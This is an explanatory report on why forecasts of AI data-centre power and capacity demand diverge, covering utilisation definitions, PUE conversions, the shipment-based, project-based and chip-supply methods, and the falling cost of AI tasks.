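# Forecasts of data-centre demand for AI: why they are hard to check and why analysts disagree about the build-out

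## What do data-centre forecasts measure, and who relies on them?

A data centre is a building that houses computers and the electrical and cooling equipment that keeps them running. Companies have long used data centres to store records and serve websites, and since the 2000s to sell cloud computing, in which customers rent computers over the internet. The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 prompted far more construction, aimed at artificial intelligence. Investors, utilities and governments now commit money based on forecasts of how much more will be built, and published figures for the same year can differ by a factor of two or more. Some of the gap reflects real disagreement about the future, and the rest arises because forecasters measure different things, or count projects at different stages, but report the results in the same unit.

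Hyperscalers are the companies that run the largest cloud data centres, chiefly Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle. Neoclouds, such as CoreWeave and Nebius, are newer companies that mainly rent out AI chips. These chips, called accelerators, carry out huge numbers of simple calculations in parallel. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs), and Nvidia dominates that market. Google designs its own type, the tensor processing unit (TPU). AI companies use accelerators for training, in which a model learns from data, and for inference, in which the finished model responds to users.

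Training spreads one job over thousands of accelerators that constantly exchange results, so it helps to pack them close together. A traditional rack (a cabinet of servers) often drew 5–10 kilowatts, according to Van Nieuwerburgh's *Financing the AI Buildout* (2026), while a current AI rack can draw well above 100. Racks that produce this much heat increasingly need liquid cooling piped to the chips, and many older buildings cannot house them without an extensive refit. Spare room in an ordinary data centre is therefore of limited use for AI.

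### Dollars, watts and watt-hours

AI companies ultimately need computing power to train models and answer users. There is no public measure of how much they need, so forecasters work from things they can count.

Capital spending, or capex, is the money that companies put into long-lived assets such as buildings, power equipment and chips. Van Nieuwerburgh puts the combined capex of the five hyperscalers at about $97 billion in 2020, more than $400 billion in 2025 and a projected $800 billion or more in 2026. These totals cover whole companies, so they include Amazon's warehouses as well as its data centres. *AI Data Center Build Advances at Full Speed*, Arnold's analysis for the research firm BloombergNEF, covers a different group, the 14 largest publicly owned data-centre operators, and puts their capex at close to $750 billion for 2026. It also counts over 23 gigawatts (GW) of capacity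 under construction worldwide. The spending and capacity figures cannot substitute for each other. Computing equipment makes up about two-thirds of the cost of an AI campus, by Van Nieuwerburgh's estimate, so more expensive chips can raise capex without adding a megawatt (MW) of capacity.

IT capacity is the power that a data centre can supply to its computing equipment. A gigawatt, or a thousand megawatts, is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. Interconnection capacity is larger for the same site. *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026), a study from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory (LBNL), defines it as the maximum power a data centre requests from the grid, including cooling, other systems and a design margin. Operators routinely reserve extra power for planned growth that sometimes doesn't happen, according to research by the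 Uptime Institute, an industry advisory body, reported in Computing's *Datacentres accused of hoarding power capacity as AI demand surges*.

Annual electricity use is an amount of energy, usually given in terawatt-hours (TWh). It depends on how much power a site draws from hour to hour, which may be far below the maximum it could draw.

"Utilisation" can refer to two different ratios. Capacity utilisation is the average power drawn as a share of the power capacity available. Server utilisation is the amount of work the installed chips do as a share of their maximum. The two can differ widely because an idle server still draws power, which Smith and colleagues assume is 20% of the rated maximum for an AI server. For 2030, they assume server utilisation of 80% in training but only 20% in inference, where operators must install enough machines for the busiest hours. These values rest largely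 on input from industry experts, and there is little measured data to check them against.

Load factor is a site's average power divided by the highest power it actually reached, so it leaves out capacity the site never used. *Beyond the Headlines* (Bertolacini, Ramirez and colleagues, 2026), a study by the consultancy E3 that the data-centre developer CloudHQ paid for, put the typical load factor at 80–90%. The share of reserved capacity in use can be lower, though the two are easily confused. The energy researcher Tyler Norris gives the example of a site that peaks at 80% of its rated capacity and has a load factor of 90%, which makes its capacity utilisation 0.8 × 0.9, or 72%.

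The denominator, "maximum power", can also be defined in different ways. *IT power utilization thresholds can incentivize server efficiency* (Rahkonen, 2026) points out that it can mean the rating on the equipment's nameplate, the manufacturer's estimate for a particular configuration, or the power that the data centre allocates to its computers. Few if any data centres would reach 55% of the nameplate rating.

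### Two conversions

Moving from one quantity to another takes simple arithmetic and at least one assumption. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is a facility's total energy use divided by the energy its computing equipment uses. Take a campus that draws 200 MW, with a PUE of 1.2:

200 MW ÷ 1.2 ≈ 167 MW of IT capacity

Van Nieuwerburgh, who gives this example, divides the result by the 142 kilowatts that one Nvidia GB300 rack draws and gets about 1,170 racks, or some 84,000 GPUs at 72 per rack. The answer depends on the ratio used. Smith and colleagues expect a PUE of about 1.14 in 2030 for facilities serving AI equipment, which would leave 176 MW for computing, and 1.36 for all US data centres together, which would leave 147 MW. In McKinsey's *Powering AI*, 84 GW of new IT load corresponds to about 120 GW of total power demand, a ratio of 1.43, which would leave 140 MW.

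The second conversion starts from energy. The central LBNL estimate for US data centres in 2030 is 649 TWh, or 11.8% of the country's electricity. A year has 8,760 hours, so:

649 TWh ÷ 8,760 hours ≈ 74 GW of average draw

74 GW ÷ 0.50 ≈ 148 GW of interconnection capacity

The first line is reliable, given the figure of 649. The second assumes a capacity utilisation of 50%, which Smith and colleagues call poorly documented, and an error in that percentage would change the answer a lot.

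| Assumed capacity utilisation | Interconnection capacity needed for 649 TWh |
|---|---|
| 40% | 185 GW |
| 50% | 148 GW |
| 60% | 123 GW |
| 72% | 103 GW |
| 90% | 82 GW |

A planner who mistakes a 90% load factor for capacity utilisation would use the bottom row. When converting power to energy instead, the same mistake overstates demand. A 500 MW connection supplies 3.9 TWh a year at 90% utilisation and 2.2 TWh at 50%.

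ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, has made one of the few checks based on measurements, comparing the power data centres requested with what they later used. In its *Long-Term Hourly Peak Demand and Energy Forecast* (2025), sites due to enter service between 2022 and 2024 peaked, on average, at 49.8% of the power requested. Average draw must be lower than this peak, so the result does not directly support the 50% utilisation figure. With a load factor of 80–90%, capacity utilisation would be 40–45%, and 649 TWh would need 165–186 GW. The ratio could rise, however, because some of these new sites were probably still installing equipment, and operators are trying to get more out of each connection.

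Electricity use can rise without new construction. In one LBNL scenario, inference servers are used more heavily and draw more power when idle, which raises 2030 consumption to 782 TWh with the same equipment. The 148 GW of connections would then run at about 60% of capacity.

### From announcement to working chips

A gigawatt of announced data-centre capacity can take years to come into operation. A developer announces a site, sometimes with little more than land and a plan, and asks a utility or grid operator for power. The developer then signs contracts for electricity, and often with a tenant, before construction begins. A site is energised once it has power and can run, but its operator can keep installing chips for some time after that. The order of these steps varies, and some developers generate their own electricity instead of using the grid. The pipeline is all capacity that has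 been announced but not finished.

Figures for the data-centre build-out differ widely depending on whether they count capacity that has been announced, is due in a given year, or has come online. Sightline Climate (2026), a data firm, tracks 190 GW of large data centres worldwide announced since 2024. At least 16 GW of that was due in 2026. Early that year, about 5 GW of the 16 was under construction and roughly 11 GW had only been announced, although building typically takes 12–18 months. According to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026), which reported the same research, nearly 6 GW came online in 2025, a record.

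Requests for power are higher still. Texas had an estimated 474 GW of interconnection requests when its governor called for an audit of every data centre in the queue, which led ERCOT to delay its review (Walton, 2026). Demand on the whole Texas grid peaked at 82.8 GW in June 2026, a record for that month. Customers commit to only some of the power they request. The utility AEP had 190 GW of requests in its raw queue but customer commitments for 24 GW by 2030, including 18 GW for data centres (S&P Global, 2025). It also matters what counts as committed. ERCOT's 2025 forecast separated signed agreements with money behind them from requests that an officer of a transmission company had only vouched for by letter.

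The last stages are the hardest to see from outside. By June 2026, ERCOT (2026) had approved 8,926 MW of large loads to energise, a category that includes cryptocurrency mines and factories as well as data centres. The sites' individual peak draws that month added up to 3,966 MW, or 44% of the approved amount. ERCOT treats this as the amount now operational. Power readings cannot show whether the other 56% reflects empty halls, installed chips that draw less than their rating, or requests that were too large from the start.

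### Who uses the forecasts, and what a mistake costs

Investors have more at stake in these forecasts as more of the money comes from outside the hyperscalers. Van Nieuwerburgh projects that the five companies' capital spending will exceed their combined operating cash flow for the first time in 2026, and describes a shift towards leases, joint ventures, private credit and other borrowing. If demand falls short of forecasts, lenders and landlords, who depend on a small number of tenants, are left with specialised buildings and ageing chips of uncertain resale value. If forecasts are too low, a company that builds too little may lose customers to one that built more.

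Utilities have to act on forecasts earlier than anyone else. A large gas plant takes about four years to plan and build, and an overhead transmission line takes more than ten, according to *Why data center growth forecasts are essential to mitigating their impact*, an article by a consultant at E3 in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. As an example of forecasting too high, the article describes the Washington Public Power Supply System, which started five nuclear plants because forecasters expected demand in the Pacific Northwest to keep growing at 7% a year. Growth slowed, only one plant was finished, and in 1983 the utility announced that it could not pay $2.25 billion of bonds. Some customers in the region are still paying for reactors that never ran. Forecasting too low can cause blackouts. In August 2020, a heatwave drove demand in California above planning targets, and nearly half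 a million people lost power. In a Capgemini survey reported in TechInformed's *AI demand turns data center capacity into a performance problem*, more than three-quarters of utilities said they struggle to forecast future needs accurately.

When a forecast is wrong, households and other businesses can end up paying much of the cost. Bertolacini and colleagues note that, historically, a utility's other customers largely carried the risk that a big industrial user would leave. They count 25 utilities in 19 US states that now have special tariffs for data centres, many with minimum charges and collateral. Regulated utilities earn an authorised return on what they invest, so they have reason to welcome a high forecast. London Economics International's *Uncertainty and upward bias are inherent in data center electricity demand projections* (2025), commissioned by the Southern Environmental Law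 Center, an advocacy group, examines the tendency towards high forecasts. McKinsey, which advises the industry, sees underbuilding as the greater near-term risk, arguing that other users could take up any surplus power.

Forecasts can also raise prices before anything is built. The Institute for Energy Research, an advocacy group, blames higher load forecasts for a rise in capacity costs, which are the payments that keep power plants available for peak hours. It says these costs rose from $2.2 billion in 2023 to $14.7 billion in 2024 and $16.1 billion in the next auction. Forecasts were probably not the only cause, since plant retirements can also raise these costs by reducing supply.

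Governments use the same numbers to approve power lines, set tariffs and decide on tax breaks. The Texas utility commissioner Courtney Hjaltman told colleagues that "every decision that we make" depends on the forecast's accuracy, the San Antonio Current reported. Yet when ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, released its preliminary long-term forecast in April 2026, it called the forecast "not a prediction of what will be built" and said it believed actual growth would be lower.

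People who forecast AI progress need to estimate the stock of computing, because more of it allows larger training runs and more experiments. The research group Epoch AI tracks the construction of major AI sites through satellite images, permits and public documents, and publishes the results for free. The research firm SemiAnalysis sells a comparable model to companies, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. If an estimate of capacity is wrong, these forecasters get the timing wrong. US interconnection capacity grows by 22% a year in LBNL's central estimate, and at that rate an overestimate by a factor of two puts a given level of capacity about three and a half years too early. The timing error would be smaller for computing, which grows faster than power capacity because each generation of chips does more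 work per watt.

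## How are the forecasts built, and why do they differ so much?

Forecasters start from something they can see today and project it forward. Some count the servers and chips that suppliers ship, and some count building projects. Others start from the number of chips the world's factories can make, or from an assumption about how much people will use AI. The choice of starting point can change a forecast by tens of gigawatts, even within one firm.

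### Counting equipment shipments

The LBNL study by Smith and colleagues, which the US Department of Energy funded, sets out its method more fully than most. It covers all US data centres except cryptocurrency mines. The calculation begins with the installed base, meaning the number of machines switched on in a given year:

installed base this year = installed base last year + shipments this year − retirements this year

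Each machine retires after a fixed service life, so the number retired in a given year equals the number shipped one service life earlier. Servers with accelerators last five years. Annual accelerator shipments rise from just over 7 million in 2024 to 19 million in 2030. By then nearly 19 million AI servers are running, alongside 29.6 million conventional ones.

The next step is to estimate how much power each kind of server draws, averaged over the year. For AI servers:

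average power = T × (α × rated power) + (1 − T) × idle power

Rated power is the manufacturer's stated maximum, α is the fraction of it that a busy server draws, and T is the fraction of the year that the server is busy. In 2030, training takes about 20% of AI-server power and inference takes the rest. With utilisation of 80% in training and 20% in inference, T averages 0.20 × 0.80 + 0.80 × 0.20, or 0.32. Suppose that a busy server draws 80% of its rated power and an idle one draws 20%:

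0.32 × 0.80 + 0.68 × 0.20 ≈ 0.39

The average AI server then draws 39% of its rated power. Smith and colleagues multiply average power by the installed base and the hours in a year, add up all the types of equipment (including storage and networking), and scale the result by PUE:

IT electricity = sum of (installed base × average power × 8,760 hours)

total electricity = IT electricity × PUE

This produces the study's reference case, a central estimate of 649 TWh for 2030. Smith and colleagues then vary some inputs to see how much the estimate changes.

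| Scenario | What changes | US electricity use in 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | – | 649 TWh |
| Fewer chips | 15% fewer accelerators shipped | 578 TWh |
| Shorter chip life | 4 years instead of 5 | 590 TWh |
| More custom chips | 15% more custom accelerators shipped | 664 TWh |
| Higher inference energy | Idle power and inference utilisation both 30% instead of 20% | 782 TWh |
| All low values together | | 521 TWh |
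| All high values together | | 843 TWh |

Smith and colleagues hold sales constant, so a shorter chip life leaves fewer machines running. They don't assume that chips that wear out sooner lead to more sales, because they reason that buyers have already allowed for how long the chips last.

Inference has the largest effect. With the higher values, T rises to 0.40 and average power rises to 0.40 × 0.80 + 0.60 × 0.30 = 0.50 of rated power. That is 28% more than before, the same increase that Smith and colleagues report. More than half of the increase comes from idle power, on which the evidence conflicts. Measurements at Brookhaven National Laboratory put idle power at 20% of the rating, and a hardware architect at a major chipmaker confirmed that figure. Other industry experts suggested that it could reach 50% in AI data centres, where operators may keep servers in a more active state so they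 respond quickly. If every AI server idled at 50%, which is an extreme case, the same formula would raise their consumption by about half and bring the national total to roughly 850–900 TWh, above the published range.

The range of 521–843 TWh is hard to interpret as a probability range. Smith and colleagues calculate its ends by setting every input to its extreme value at once, a combination they consider unlikely. They also do not model power shortages, technological breakthroughs or a change in market conditions, which could push demand outside the range.

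### Where the shipment figures come from

The accelerator counts in the LBNL model are themselves estimates, sold by the market-research firm IDC. Smith and colleagues compare them with figures from a competitor, Omdia. Analysts at such firms combine server makers' production reports, the capacity of chip factories and memory suppliers, and information from industry contacts. They also estimate total revenue from accelerator sales and divide it by an assumed average price to get the number of units. Customers place orders only six months to two years ahead, so the figures for 2030 extend well past any existing orders.

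Converting revenue to units can produce large revisions. Suppose an analyst expects sales of $400 billion at an average price of $20,000, which makes 20 million chips. If the analyst then raises the expected average price to $40,000, the count falls to 10 million, although expected spending is unchanged. Something similar happened to the IDC forecast. LBNL obtained successive editions, and Smith and colleagues found that the newer ones cut expected 2030 shipments by as much as half. Meanwhile, IDC substantially raised its revenue projections between mid-2025 and December 2025. The market was moving towards fewer, more expensive and more powerful chips.

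An accelerator contains one or more dies, the pieces of silicon that do the computing. Its power use grows with the area of silicon, so electricity demand depends on the number and size of the dies as well as the number of chips. IDC therefore forecasts future high-end GPUs in units equivalent to Nvidia's B300, counting a chip with twice as much silicon as two B300s. This makes the forecast less sensitive to how manufacturers package their products, but it only works for estimating electricity use if power per unit of silicon stays steady. London Economics International found that this figure rose by about 3% a year between 2016 and 2024. If that continued from 2026, chips shipped in 2030 would draw about 13% more power than LBNL's method allows for.

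Custom accelerators, such as Google's TPUs, are even harder to count. Their manufacturers usually report revenue from custom chips as a single total, and the companies that use them rarely disclose how many they install. IDC estimates only a worldwide figure and uses it for the United States too, which assumes that every custom chip is installed there. Google rents out TPUs in Taiwan, Hong Kong and the Netherlands, so the US count is probably too high, though nobody has published data showing by how much. Omdia's worldwide forecast for custom chips is well above IDC's, possibly because it includes chips for purposes other than AI.

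Forecasters can use almost the same method and still produce very different figures. The International Energy Agency (IEA) projected in April 2025 that US data centres would use 425 TWh in 2030, according to Breakthrough Energy's *The U.S. and China drive data center power consumption*. Smith and colleagues describe the IEA's approach as broadly consistent with their own, and attribute the 224 TWh gap between the two forecasts to assumptions about shipments.

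*The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, published by the IEA in April 2026, projects that worldwide data-centre consumption will grow from 485 TWh in 2025 to 950 TWh in 2030, close to the path the IEA had set out a year earlier. LBNL's reference case implies about 234 TWh for the United States in 2025. If the LBNL and IEA figures were both right, data centres in the rest of the world would use about 250 TWh in 2025 and only about 300 TWh in 2030, and the US share would rise from 48% to 68%. That is possible, but more likely one of the two forecasts is wrong.

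### Counting building projects

A forecaster can also list the data centres that developers are building or planning, and estimate how many will be running by a given year. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a non-profit funded mainly by utilities, did this for February 2026. EPRI's *Powering Intelligence 2026 FAQs* (2026) gives the share of projects at each stage that its researchers assume will be operating by 2030.

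| EPRI scenario | Under construction | Advanced planning | Early planning | Share of US electricity in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Most | 25% | None | 9% |
| Medium | All | 75% | 10% | 13% |
| High | All | 100% | 30% | 17% |

These percentages are assumptions, and EPRI does not present them as measured completion rates. They have a proportionally larger effect on added capacity than on total capacity. *Powering Intelligence*, EPRI's brief on the same scenarios, puts IT capacity at 35–44 GW in 2024 and 56–132 GW in 2030. If the starting point is 40 GW, developers add 16 GW in the low scenario and 92 GW in the high one, nearly six times as much.

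Unlike counting chips, counting projects takes account of whether there is somewhere to install the equipment and shows where the demand will be. Location matters a great deal to a utility. Xie, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Large-Scale Data Center Integration in Power Systems*, point out that large sites cluster together, so errors about where they will be built do not average out. Even if a national forecast is right, one region could build power plants for a campus that ends up in another.

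The weak point of this method is that it depends on announcements. EPRI's projections are about 60% higher than those it made in 2024, mainly because developers announced and started so many more projects. BloombergNEF, which sells energy forecasts, also gives growth in announced projects as the biggest reason for the latest increase in its forecast. But at a briefing covered in Inside Climate News' *Data Center Forecasts Keep Climbing and So Does Public Opposition*, the firm's analysts acknowledged that most of the newly announced capacity is at an early stage, with few details available. The IEA looked at the same surge in projects and left its 2030 figure almost unchanged, because it expects shortages of chips, memory and grid equipment to hold back construction.

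A project list is also less useful for forecasting later years, because projects that will open in 2034 may not have been proposed yet. EPRI says that demand after 2030 will probably depend on future announcements.

### Working back from chip production

Data centres need chips, so chip production can be used to check how many data centres could plausibly be built. London Economics International tried this in a July 2025 study for the Southern Environmental Law Center. It added up data-centre forecasts from utilities and grid operators that cover 77% of the US electricity sector, which implied 57 GW of new demand between 2025 and 2030. The firm then estimated that each new AI chip accounts for 1,500–1,750 watts, including its share of cooling and other equipment. Dividing the new demand by the power per chip gave about 5.8 million new chips a year.

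Finally, London Economics compared this with what factories could make. Nvidia, AMD and Intel shipped 3.85 million data-centre GPUs in 2023, and the firm projected world capacity to reach 7.9 million chips a year by 2030. The US forecasts would then require more than 90% of the new chips made in those six years. Since the United States accounts for slightly less than half of world chip demand, the firm concluded that the forecasts were not credible.

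London Economics's estimate of chip production was probably far too low. It implies that about 4.6 million chips were produced worldwide in 2024, whereas the LBNL count by Smith and colleagues is just over 7 million. Some of the difference is custom chips, which London Economics left out, but even without them the LBNL count includes about 5.1 million GPUs. London Economics also applied growth rates for the whole semiconductor industry, but accelerator production can grow faster because factories can switch to it from other products. In the LBNL model, accelerator shipments reach 19 million by 2030, 2.4 times the worldwide maximum implied by London Economics's estimate. Chip supply therefore does not show that the utilities' forecasts are too high, though they may be for other reasons.

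### One firm, two answers

BloombergNEF has published forecasts based on projects and on chips together, so the methods can be compared without also comparing two firms. Its *Six Things to Know About BNEF’s New US Data Center Capacity Outlook* (2026) gives a base case, built from data-centre projects, of 118 GW of US capacity in 2030 and 194 GW in 2035. A second scenario starts from the AI chip sales expected by Bloomberg Intelligence, a research arm of the same company. If nothing else held construction back, those chips would need 325 GW of new capacity worldwide between 2023 and 2033, including 207 GW in the United States.

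Utility Dive reported that the two scenarios differ by 42 GW in 2030 and by 63 GW in 2033. The 2030 gap is 36% of the base case. It should probably be larger, because the chip scenario includes only AI servers, while the base case covers all data centres.

BloombergNEF offers the chip scenario as an upper bound and attributes the 42 GW gap to limits on energy supply, so the gap should not be read as the error from choosing the wrong method. Even the base case needs a lot of power from outside the grid. The firm estimates that the US grid has never connected more than 10 GW of new data-centre demand in a year. Ten more years at that rate, added to the 47 GW installed at the end of 2025, would give 147 GW in 2035. The base case is about 47 GW higher than that, and the firm expects on-site gas plants to supply nearly all of the difference.

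BloombergNEF lists four ways the gap could close. Developers could build data centres and power plants at an unprecedented rate, in which case the chip scenario would be about right. Owners could retire old chips sooner and use the same power connections for new ones, so chip sales would hold up with fewer buildings. Companies could buy fewer chips than expected, which would hurt chipmakers and their investors. Or more of the chips could go abroad.

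The last possibility could account for much of the gap. BloombergNEF assigns 64% of the new capacity to the United States. If the share were 50%, closer to the US share of chip demand that London Economics cites, the country would need about 163 GW for those chips instead of 207 GW, and the 2033 gap would shrink from 63 GW to about 19 GW. The 64% figure could still be right, because AI data centres may well be more concentrated in the United States than chip demand in general.

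### Scenarios of AI use

In principle, a forecast should start with what people will do with AI, then multiply the number of tasks by the energy each one needs. Both numbers are changing too fast for this calculation to be of much use by itself. The IEA estimates that the energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year. If AI answered every conventional internet search with simple text, it would use less than 4 TWh of electricity a year, under 1% of what data centres consume now.

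Growth in simple chatbot questions therefore cannot justify the forecasts. Kauf (2026), in *Key questions on energy and AI*, a presentation for the IEA, says the projected growth depends on newer uses such as agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves. Video generation, reasoning and agents can need hundreds or thousands of times more energy per request than simple text. If 1% of requests switch to a use that needs 1,000 times the energy and the rest stay the same, total consumption rises elevenfold. A forecaster who assumes 0.1% instead gets a doubling, and there are no comprehensive statistics on AI use to show which assumption is more accurate.

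In practice, scenarios of AI use rely heavily on the same evidence as the other methods. In early 2026, McKinsey published three scenarios for US demand in 2030: 81 GW if the roll-out of AI is constrained, 96 GW if current momentum continues, and 114 GW if demand accelerates. By July its central figure was 121 GW of IT capacity. McKinsey now considers demand up to 2030 relatively certain in all its scenarios, because of announced projects, secured grid connections and companies' spending plans. Adoption of AI makes a large difference only after that. The forecast up to 2030 is therefore largely a forecast of construction, and agreement with a count of projects would not independently confirm it.

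Forecasts can also start from spending plans. *EIR predicts 62 GW of new data center capacity in Lower 48* (Haubert, 2026) reports that the research firm Enverus forecasts 62 GW of new capacity in the contiguous United States through 2030, supported by roughly $5 trillion of hyperscaler capex. That is about $81 billion per gigawatt, but it is not the cost of building a gigawatt, because hyperscalers spend part of the money abroad and on things other than data centres, while other companies will pay for some of the US capacity. Anyone converting capex into gigawatts has to estimate these shares and the future price of chips.

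### The 2030 forecasts side by side

BloombergNEF's analysts said that the highest and lowest outside estimates of US data-centre capacity in 2030 differ by about 100 GW, roughly the capacity of all the country's nuclear plants. They named S&P, whose subsidiary 451 Research sells data-centre forecasts, as the source of the highest estimate. S&P Global's *Surging US data center power demand tests sustainability targets* (2026) gives 451 Research's figure as 183.2 GW of grid power. Bank of America expects data centres to add about 125 GW of load over five years, according to Utility Dive. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie expects US capacity to reach 110 GW by 2030, according to Bloomberg's *AI Power-Gear Spending in US Surging Up to $65 Billion (Correct)* (2026).

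The last column of the table below converts each figure, as far as possible, to the power capacity of whole sites, including cooling. It multiplies IT capacity by 1.36 (LBNL's average PUE for 2030) or 1.43 (McKinsey's ratio of total power to IT load), and converts energy to capacity by assuming 50% utilisation. Conversions from energy may be somewhat high by comparison, because the 50% refers to interconnection capacity, which includes a reserve margin.

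| Forecast | Date | Figure for 2030 | What it counts | Whole-site capacity, approx. |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BloombergNEF, projects | July 2026 | 118 GW | Installed capacity | 118 GW, or 160–169 GW if the figure is IT capacity |
| BloombergNEF, chips | July 2026 | 160 GW (118 + 42) | Upper bound with no power limits | 160 GW, or 218–229 GW if IT capacity |
| S&P Global, grid power | April 2026 | 183 GW | Hyperscale, leased and crypto sites, with cooling | 183 GW |
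| Smith and colleagues (LBNL) | June 2026 | 649 TWh (521–843) | All data centres except crypto | 148 GW for the reference case |
| Blanford and colleagues (EPRI) | February 2026 | 56–132 GW; 380–790 TWh | IT capacity and energy, with crypto | 76–189 GW |
| IEA | April 2025 | 425 TWh | Data-centre electricity use | 97 GW |
| McKinsey | July 2026 | 121 GW | IT capacity | 165–173 GW |
| Bank of America | Mid-2026 | About 125 GW added over five years | New load only | 172–189 GW, after adding 47–64 GW for existing sites |
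| Wood Mackenzie | April 2026 | 110 GW | Capacity | 110 GW, or 150–157 GW if IT capacity |

Percentages are no easier to compare, because the forecasts use different totals for US electricity consumption. For 2030, data centres' share is 11.8% in LBNL's reference case and 13% in EPRI's medium scenario. But LBNL uses a total of about 5,500 TWh, while EPRI's figures imply roughly 4,200–4,600 TWh. EPRI's medium scenario therefore comes to a little under 600 TWh, which is less than LBNL's 649 TWh.

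The lowest of McKinsey's early-2026 scenarios, at 81 GW, is 102 GW below the 451 Research figure. Narrowing this gap one step at a time helps show how much of the 100 GW range comes from definitions.

| McKinsey figure used | Whole-site capacity | Gap to 451 Research's 183 GW |
|---|---|---|
| 81 GW, low scenario, early 2026, unconverted | – | 102 GW |
| The same, with cooling and other overheads | 110–116 GW | 67–73 GW |
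| Central scenario, early 2026 (96 GW of IT) | 131–137 GW | 46–53 GW |
| Central figure, July 2026 (121 GW of IT) | 165–173 GW | 10–19 GW |

About a third of the gap between this pair of forecasts, 29–35 GW, comes from cooling and other overheads and is purely a matter of definition. The other two-thirds or so reflects uncertainty about the future, even though it arises within one firm. About 20 GW of it is the difference between McKinsey's low and central scenarios, and about 35 GW comes from McKinsey raising its central forecast within months. Once the dates and units match, the two firms' central forecasts differ surprisingly little.

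Some differences in scope can't be reliably adjusted for, and they can hide disagreement as well as exaggerate it. The 183 GW covers power from the grid. S&P Global's *Data center power demand to more than double by 2030* (2026) forecasts that on-site generation will meet about a quarter of new demand by 2030. If the 183 GW excludes that generation, the total for the same sites would be nearer 223 GW, and the gap with McKinsey would widen again by 40 GW. The 451 Research figure also includes crypto mines, which raises it relative to LBNL's.

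The same S&P article puts US capacity at 151.7 GW in 2030. A fixed difference in definition, such as whether cooling is included, cannot explain how this relates to the 183 GW figure, because the ratio between the two measures is not constant. It is 1.21 for 2030, which is a plausible PUE, but 451 Research's figure for grid power in 2025, 64.4 GW, is only 4% above the capacity figure of 62.2 GW for March 2026. S&P's summary does not define capacity, so the reason for the difference is unclear.

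BloombergNEF's base case has a similar problem. It is 118 GW, 65 GW below the 451 Research forecast, but the firm doesn't specify in its public summary whether this is IT capacity or the power of whole sites. If it is IT capacity, converting it to whole-site power narrows the gap to 14–23 GW. The two firms' estimates of existing capacity at the end of 2025 give some indirect support for that reading. 451 Research's was 64.4 GW, 1.37 times BloombergNEF's 47 GW, and cooling and other overheads would produce almost exactly that ratio. Crypto mines could also produce it, so the evidence is suggestive at best. Either way, most of the 2030 gap comes from the different estimates for 2025. If BloombergNEF's 47 GW grew at the rate 451 Research expects, it would reach 134 GW in 2030, only 16 GW above the firm's own forecast.

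Forecasts of energy use avoid the confusion over capacity, but they also start from different estimates of current use. S&P Global's *2026 US Data Centers and Energy Report* puts US data centres' electricity use at 366 TWh in 2025 and 728 TWh in 2030. The 2025 figure is three-quarters of the IEA's estimate for the whole world that year. It is also 56% higher than LBNL's figure, whereas the 2030 figure is only 12% higher. S&P and LBNL therefore differ more on how much electricity data centres already use than on how much they will use in 2030, although crypto mining may explain part of the difference.

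The gap between LBNL and the IEA is harder to explain by definitions, since both estimate annual electricity use and follow similar methods. The 224 TWh difference is equivalent to about 51 GW of grid connections at 50% capacity utilisation. Part of the gap reflects the 14 months between the two publications. The rest comes from different assumptions about how many chips companies will buy, how many of those will go to the United States, and how quickly they can get power.

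## Why can demand for AI computing not simply be extrapolated?

The simplest forecast of demand for AI computing extends recent growth into the future. This is risky because demand is the product of two quantities that are moving fast in opposite directions:

computing needed = amount of AI work done × computing needed per unit of work

People and companies give AI far more work each year, while better chips, software and models reduce the computing needed for a given task. A forecast depends on the small difference between the rate at which work grows and the rate at which computing per task falls, and neither rate is well known.

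### A worked example

Roodman and Bye (2026) estimated how fast AI costs are falling in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, an article for Epoch AI. For five benchmarks, or standard tests, covering mathematics, science and games such as chess, they found the lowest cost of reaching a given score at different dates. That cost fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. For example, the cost of scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science fell from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents within 18 months.

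Suppose everything people use AI for gets cheaper at this rate. If use grows 20-fold a year, spending grows about 1.5-fold a year (20 ÷ 13) and 8.6-fold in five years. If use grows 10-fold a year, which is still very fast, spending falls by about 23% a year, to about a quarter of its starting level in five years.

The 13-fold figure is also an average. Costs fell 7–10-fold a year on games and 16–19-fold on maths. The table gives spending after five years as a multiple of today's spending.

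| Growth in use | Cost falls 7-fold a year | Cost falls 13-fold a year | Cost falls 19-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold a year | 6.0 | 0.27 | 0.04 |
| 20-fold a year | 190 | 8.6 | 1.3 |

Costs don't fall at a steady rate. Roodman and Bye found that the cost of reaching a given score falls 75-fold a year at first, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. The right rate for a forecast therefore depends on whether people mostly use AI for tasks it has only recently become able to do.

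### Why the example is only an illustration

The example assumes that buyers keep buying the same quality of AI, but they tend to move to stronger models. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) tracks the models sold on OpenRouter, a marketplace that resells access to models from most developers. Prices there are per token, a small piece of text that a model reads or writes. The price for a fixed level of capability, speed and other features fell 71% a year between early 2024 and October 2026. The average price that customers paid fell only 17% a year, because they took most of the improvement as better models rather than lower prices.

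If the price in the example fell by 17% a year instead of 13-fold, tenfold growth in use would raise spending 8.3-fold a year, which no economy could sustain for long. The same growth in use can therefore imply that spending falls sharply or grows unsustainably fast, depending on which price the forecaster chooses.

Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) found in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* that models as good as the best of 2023 had become about 1,000 times cheaper, while the average price paid per token had stayed roughly constant. Tasks are also getting longer, and a stronger model may use many more tokens before it answers. According to *The Price of Progress* (2025), the price of running the most advanced models has been rising 3–18-fold a year, even as the price of achieving any given benchmark score falls.

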